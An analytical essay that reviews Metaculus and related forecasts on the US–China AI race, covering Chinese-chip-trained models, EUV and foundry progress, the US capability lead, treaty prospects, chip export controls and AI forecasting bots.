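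According to Chi and Xu, Meituan later finished the full training of LongCat-2.0 on its 50,000 domestic accelerators, in June. In early December the state-owned operator China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, which it reportedly trained from start to finish on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. ByteDance has since confirmed that it pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on domestic chips. DeepSeek may follow. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper report from November, but a plan made that late is unlikely to produce a finished model before the deadline.

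Chinese firms have now trained large models on Chinese chips, but it is unclear whether any of these models counts as "frontier". A test based on compute could exclude very good models. GLM-5 uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token and was pre-trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual approximation. That is about a third of the estimate for GPT-4, although GLM-5 ranked first among open models when it came out. By 2025 the largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ operations, so GLM-5 would fail a test that required a tenth of the largest run, regardless of which chips Zhipu used.

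LongCat-2.0 has a better chance. If each of Meituan's accelerators sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second, a modest rate for a modern AI chip, the cluster would need 23 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. At the same rate, China Telecom's cluster would need more than four months. The threshold has probably risen further in 2026, but a cluster of Meituan's size could reach a considerably higher one in a few months. The question had not resolved by June 2026 and is due to resolve on 1 January 2027. If the administrators accept LongCat-2.0 as a frontier model, the answer should be Yes.

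### Forecasts of Chinese chip manufacturing

Most of the tournament's long-range questions are about manufacturing. The June 2026 figures come from Metaculus's question about EUV in Chinese volume production and from the list of similar questions beside it. A fab is a chip factory, and a foundry is a company that makes chips for other companies.

| Event | Earlier forecast | June 2026 | Forecasters in June |
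|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firm markets an EUV machine before 2033 | 80% (September 2025) | 90% | 55 |
| Chinese fab uses EUV in volume production before 2033 | 90% (September 2025) | 87% | 51 |
| Volume production at 5 nm or better before 2030 | 99% (undated) | 85% | 49 |
| The same at 3 nm or better | 90% (undated) | 75% | 49 |
| The same at 2 nm or better | 49% (undated) | 44% | 49 |
| Process with over 150 million transistors per mm² by 2027 | 79% (2025) | 21% | 44 |
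| Chinese foundry with 20% of the market before 2033 | 70% (October 2025) | 53% | 68 |
| Chinese foundry worth 20% of TSMC in 2028 | 30% (undated) | 23% | 64 |

China doesn't need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for the 5 nm forecast to come true. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's most advanced process, its third-generation 7 nm. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. The process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 6 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next generation could reach 137.8 million with DUV machines, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm, though at higher cost and with more risk of defects.

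That makes the forecast of 85% before 2030 plausible, especially as node names are partly marketing. The 75% forecast for 3 nm is harder to defend. The generation after next might reach 163.6 million, but SMIC would have to connect the transistors from the back of the wafer, a major change to how it builds chips. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab achieve volume production at &lt;N nm nodes* (2023) also requires volume production, and SMIC has not yet managed an acceptable yield (the share of working chips) even at 5 nm.

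The teardown also helps explain why the density forecast had fallen from 79% in 2025 to 21%. SMIC's density was a quarter below the threshold with half a year left, and its likely next process would also fall short. A forecast of 21% looks high unless the criteria allow Huawei's counting method, which adds up the transistors in stacked chips.

The market-share forecast of 53% is hard to justify. According to Manifold's copy of the question, one foundry must take 20% of worldwide foundry revenue in at least one quarter. SMIC had revenue of $8 billion in 2024, and TSMC had $122 billion in 2025. If these were the only two foundries in the world, SMIC's share would be only about 6%. That share would have to more than triple while TSMC benefits from the boom in AI chips. SMIC has until 2033 and needs only one good quarter, but its chance is probably still below 50%.

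Forecasters think Nvidia, AMD and Google are each unlikely to have AI chips made in China before 2033. In June 2026 they put the chance at 8% for Nvidia, 5% for AMD and 4% for Google. In October 2025 they had put it at 5% for each.

### The case for EUV in the late 2030s

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, is much less optimistic about EUV than Metaculus forecasters. It estimates when Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips will enter large-scale commercial use. Only ASML has brought such machines to market, so the forecast starts from how long ASML took.

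One method assumes that China's whole effort will take as long as the original one. Commercial development of EUV began with an industry consortium in 1997, and TSMC started 5 nm production with ASML's machines 23 years later, in 2020. Adding 23 years to 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, gives 2038. Counting from 2021, when Huawei took a central role and the work became more serious, gives 2044.

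The other method starts from China's prototype EUV machine, which a government project built partly from second-hand ASML components. As of 2025, it could reportedly produce EUV light but not working chips. The AI Futures Project compares it to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML's technology took another 12 to 14 years to reach 5 nm production. At the same pace, China would get there between 2037 and 2039.

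The project presents these dates as a starting point for forecasters to adjust. China could be faster because it knows which approach works. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin droplets, and China can skip that step. China has also hired former ASML employees, hackers have stolen company secrets, and the state will pay for research that has no business case. AI may also speed up the design work. But China could also be slower, because its suppliers of lenses, lasers and chemicals have much less experience than ASML's, and a delay in one essential part holds up the whole machine. Engineers also need a working factory to find a new machine's faults, and Chinese chipmakers have so far preferred to use ASML's machines wherever they can.

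A single example is a weak basis for a forecast, and the first method is sensitive to the starting date. China began an earlier state lithography programme in 2008. Counting from then would give 2031, within the Metaculus deadline, although that programme mainly targeted the older DUV technology. The second method seems more reliable because it starts from a real machine, but it depends on how comparable that machine is to ASML's demonstration machines.

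### How much of the gap comes from definitions

The AI Futures Project forecasts a later stage than the Metaculus questions do. Its comparison with ASML can also provide estimated dates for the stages in between, if ASML's intervals are added to the date of China's 2025 prototype.

| Stage | ASML | China at ASML's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration machine | 2006–2008 | 2025 |
| First full prototype | 2010 | 2027–2029 |
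| First machine for high-volume production | 2017 | 2034–2036 |
| First commercial chips made with EUV, at 7 nm | 2019 | 2036–2038 |
| Commercial 5 nm chips | 2020 | 2037–2039 |

Definitions could explain the entire gap for *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023). If offering a full prototype for sale counts as marketing it, China could do so by 2029 without being any faster than ASML, and the 90% forecast would be compatible with large-scale use in the late 2030s. The same applies to a related Metaculus question on when China will manufacture EUV equipment domestically, where the median forecast in June 2026 was May 2027. The AI Futures Project points out that a single prototype might satisfy that question's wording, "fully functional EUV lithography machine".

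Accepting any process node instead of 5 nm brings the date for volume production forward by only a year, to 2036–2038. To meet the 2033 deadline, China would have to get from its prototype to commercial chips in at most about two-thirds of the time ASML took. The title doesn't require the machine to be Chinese, so an imported one might count, but export controls have kept every ASML EUV machine out of China. "Volume" could also cover a small, heavily subsidised production line. *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), a RAND Forecasting Initiative question, left less room for interpretation by requiring machines that could process at least 90 wafers an hour.

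The two Metaculus forecasts are also hard to reconcile. If volume production requires a machine that is already on the market, 87% for volume production and 90% for marketing imply that, once a machine is marketed, there is a 97% chance that volume production follows before 2033. By comparison, ASML took nine years to get from its 2010 prototype to commercial chips. In September 2025 the forecast for volume production was higher than the one for marketing, at 90% against 80%. That would make sense if forecasters expected Huawei or the state to build machines for their own factories and never sell them. It is more likely that two small groups answered similar questions without comparing them, and that the 87% is too high.

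## The questions of 2025 and 2026: the US lead, agreements with China and US policy

On 11 June 2025 Metaculus opened a series of questions based on *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the scenario, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, which sets off rapid self-improvement and an arms race between the United States and China. The series tests the scenario through milestones in AI capabilities, the race between the two countries and government oversight (ChristianWilliams, 2025, *Forecast AI 2027*). Kokotajlo and his co-authors advised Metaculus on the questions.

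### How far ahead the United States will be

Forecasters on Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) estimate the United States' lead, in months, on three AI benchmarks on 1 January 2027. RE-Bench sets AI agents research-engineering tasks, FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, and the third is labelled only "Top Capabilities Benchmark". Forecasting closes on 28 February 2027, so late forecasters can look up results that earlier ones had to guess.

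| Benchmark | Forecast lead, October 2025 | Forecast lead, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 2.39 months | 1.97 months |
| FrontierMath | 2.93 months | 2.31 months |
| Top Capabilities Benchmark | 3.05 months | 1.85 months |

These leads are short compared with past measurements. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that American developers had built every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025, when its data end. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

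Part of the difference arises because Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each AI model, so a lab can catch up on one benchmark while remaining well behind on the index. To produce the scores, Epoch uses a statistical method that estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the capability score that best predicts a model's results on all of them.

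The length of the Chinese lag also depends on which dates are compared. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking scored 145.3 on Epoch's index when it came out in July 2025, slightly less than OpenAI's o3 at 146.8. OpenAI had released o3 to customers three months earlier but announced it seven months earlier, so the lag could be three months or seven. It then grows every day until the next Chinese release.

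The most detailed estimate for 2026 came after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi-K3 on 16 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared Kimi-K3 with earlier American models on two indexes. In the table, "latest gap" is the time since American models reached about Kimi-K3's score, and "trend gap" is the distance between lines fitted to each country's best models.

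| Index | Latest gap | Trend gap |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among Kimi-K3's strengths. scaling01 prefers Epoch's index as a measure of general ability, though Kimi-K3's score on it was still preliminary.

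The Metaculus forecasts are close to the Artificial Analysis figures, but Kimi-K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, one of the three benchmarks in the question. It scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. If the question measures the lead as the time since an American model first reached the best foreign score, a lead of 2.3 months on 1 January requires a foreign model to match the best American score of late October. That would be a big improvement in less than half a year, so the June forecast for FrontierMath looks too low.

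It could still turn out right if scores bunch together near the top of the benchmark, or if the administrators count a model from another country, since the question is about the rest of the world and not just China. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, and counting Gemini as foreign could shrink the American lead to almost nothing.

For late 2026 there is only a projection, by scaling01, of when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The recent trends of Moonshot and Z.ai give dates in the last ten days of December 2026, and the trend for China as a whole gives March 2027. If the Moonshot and Z.ai trends hold, the gap in general capability at the end of 2026 would be eight to nine months, close to Epoch's earlier average. The projection relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview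 and on trends that a single strong release could change.

### Agreements with China

In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. An older Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), covers any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development, including one that other countries also join. Its 2025 subquestion resolved No with a baseline score of 98.2, which matches a steady forecast of about 1%.

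| Treaty before | October 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 19% |
| 2035 | 30% | 30% |
| 2040 | 37% | 40% |

The October 2024 figures come from an earlier copy of Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*. Donald Trump returned to the presidency between the two copies, but the forecasts barely changed.

The treaty question seems much easier to satisfy than the one about limits, because a treaty that only monitored development would count. Yet the forecasts imply similar odds. A 19% chance over the four and a half years from July 2025 is between 4% and 5% a year. At that rate, the chance over the two and a half years from June 2026 to the end of 2028 would be about 11%, compared with 9% for an agreement on limits. Forecasters may think an informal agreement is easier to reach than a treaty, which would offset the limits question's stricter requirement.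 If they don't, the 9% looks high or the 19% looks low.

A much smaller group of 11 forecasters was more pessimistic about the near term. In a Metaculus conditional pair, they put the chance of a US–China AI treaty at 1% if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it didn't. The ban or sale condition resolved Yes, and the treaty question then resolved No.

The two governments have talked more about AI since May 2026, when Trump visited China. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, ending a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. The previous round, in May 2024, led to an agreement later that year on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new talks would aim to stop powerful models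 from reaching non-state actors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a broad framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended narrow topics, such as a way to communicate about AI incidents.

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September produced something close to that. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a China–US AI Dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also announced the dialogue; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups.

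Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement.

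Neither government has announced a signed treaty on AI, and none of these steps meets the wording of the two Metaculus questions. Keeping humans involved in military decisions restricts how armed forces use AI, not how companies develop it, and a channel for incidents isn't a means of monitoring development.

The dialogue is still a reason to raise both forecasts slightly, because it gives the two countries somewhere to negotiate. But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition makes a treaty much less likely while he is in office, and his term covers all of the time left before the 2029 deadline and most of the time left before the 2030 one.

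### Government control and the US share of compute

*AI 2027* also describes growing government involvement in the leading American AI company. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) asks whether the government will take control of a company or project before 2029. The forecast was 20% in late 2025, with 82 forecasters, and 23% in June 2026.

IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* suggests that the Metaculus forecast is high. Its forecasters gave a 28% chance, and its subject specialists 40%, that a government-led project would build and acquire an advanced AI system, called AIR-10 in the study. Participants thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium (14%), followed by a single private contractor (9%). But the clearest cases of the government taking control, a nationalised company (4%) and legal compulsion of a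 private one (3%), total only 7%. The Metaculus forecast makes more sense if a government-led consortium would count as control of a "project".

In June 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) gave a 10% chance that the government would have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. Only 18 people had answered by then. The export order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models in June 2026 had much the same effect as a veto for a time, though it was not a general veto over deployment. It should have raised this forecast considerably, and the forecast on government control somewhat less.

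In autumn 2025, 85 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government acquire stock* (2025) gave a 3% chance that the US government would buy stock in any semiconductor company on a selected list before 2026. The estimate was probably low mainly because the deadline was so close.

In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters estimated that 62.8% of the world's AI computing performance would be in the United States on 1 January 2028. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on 2 December, provides a rough check. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In 2027 the American total would be about 7 times as large if Washington made deals with Beijing, and 12 times as large if it enforced its controls strictly. Applied to the Metaculus estimate, those ratios give Chinese firms the equivalent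 of about 9% of the world's compute in the first case and 5% in the second. That would leave more than a quarter for everyone else, which is plausible.

After 2027, the outcome depends more on Chinese chip factories. With strict enforcement, Rhodium Group expects a ratio of 17 to 1 in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, but only 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. The tournament's questions on Chinese manufacturing are therefore at least as relevant to the compute race as those on US policy.

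### Chip controls from the H20 to remote access

American policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to stay within the export limits, but in April the company said it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. The Trump administration reversed course in July and then offered to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*, reported that Nvidia had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter covered by its August results. By then Chinese officials were pressing companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

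These reversals should have raised the forecasts for Chinese chips, because buyers could no longer count on American supply. The forecast probability that a Chinese frontier model would be trained mainly on Chinese chips rose to about 85% by September 2025, although part of the rise may have come before the reversals.

Attention then moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and much more powerful generation of chips. Trump had suggested in August that he might allow sales of a version of it to China, but he made no such offer when he met Xi in the autumn. This relieved officials who had feared he would trade access to the chips for a wider deal. Fortune (2025) reported that concern about Blackwell had also helped motivate a bill that would require chipmakers to serve American customers before buyers in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

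In December 2025 the US government instead lifted its ban on selling China the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, in exchange for 25% of sales. According to Lilly, in *From Ban To Fee*, Nvidia expected to ship the first chips in February 2026, but Beijing had not approved the plan. The formal rule followed in January. According to ForkLog's *US Permits Export of Nvidia H200 AI Chips to China*, it required an independent laboratory to test the chips before sale. It also limited China to half the volume sold to American customers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that this would allow about 900,000 chips, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*. That is 18 times the number in the domestic cluster on which Meituan trained LongCat-2.0.

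Hardly any of the chips were delivered, though deliveries on that scale would have been a reason to lower the forecasts for both the US lead and the use of Chinese chips in training. Octagon AI (2026), an automated market summary and so a weak source, reports that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms but that none had received an H200 by 27 May. AsiaOne reported that in November Bessent still described a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. An American licence alone should therefore change these forecasts very little, while evidence that Beijing was approving purchases should change them much more.

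China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* described a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Benchmark testers could therefore still use Chinese models, so the forecast of the US lead should barely change. But the draft makes an agreement on limits look slightly less likely, because both countries would be treating AI as something to withhold from each other.

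The largest change in US policy came in November, after a scandal over chips reaching China through other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. Leaks revealed close personal ties between one of its executives and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned at the request of Nvidia's board. According to Rhodium Group, reports also said that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's export-control bureau. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other south-east Asian entities to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that exporters generally need a licence to supply.

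The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that a rule against renting chips abroad was nearly ready. The Information also put the Nvidia chip sales to China enabled by these ties at more than $7 billion, which would be over 230,000 chips at $30,000 each.

BIS (2026), the export-control bureau, released the rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out three main changes:

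- Advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country.
- Advanced chips also need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.
- Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that chips from unapproved designers fall outside the controls.

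The first change closes much of the gap behind Metaculus's 2024 question on Chinese developers' access to American cloud computing. It comes too late to affect the US lead on 1 January 2027 much, because developers will already have trained most of the models that count, but it should have more effect later. Strict enforcement would raise the estimated American share of compute in 2028, since some chips meant for south-east Asia would probably go to American data centres instead.

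If the change for foundries makes it harder for Chinese designers to use factories abroad, more of their orders will go to SMIC. That would make it slightly more likely that a Chinese foundry will reach a fifth of the world market before 2033, which Metaculus forecasters put at 53%.

### AI forecasters

Metaculus runs separate tournaments to test AI forecasting bots. *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* describes a contest that runs three times a year, with $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions each time. A smaller contest of about 60 questions starts every two weeks.

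Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI would be among the site's best forecasters. An early copy of the question showed a median of July 2027, with the middle half of the probability between February 2026 and January 2029. Only 14 people had answered by January 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review published that year, still found professional forecasters ahead of the bots, but it relied partly on tournaments from 2025. AI systems have since improved, and the best now appear to match top human forecasters, which would be earlier than the median but well within the range.

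Some of the improvement comes from simple corrections to language models' probabilities, which are often too close to 50%. A method called Platt scaling uses past results to adjust them, and in one experiment in the review it reduced the average squared error of the forecasts from 0.0999 to 0.0934. Bots can also update every forecast daily, which would be most useful on questions like these, where a few dozen people answer and many let their forecasts lapse.

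Better forecasters cannot make up for questions that miss the important events. For example, neither of the Metaculus questions on agreements covers the one that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, even though it may be the most definite commitment on AI that the two presidents have made.
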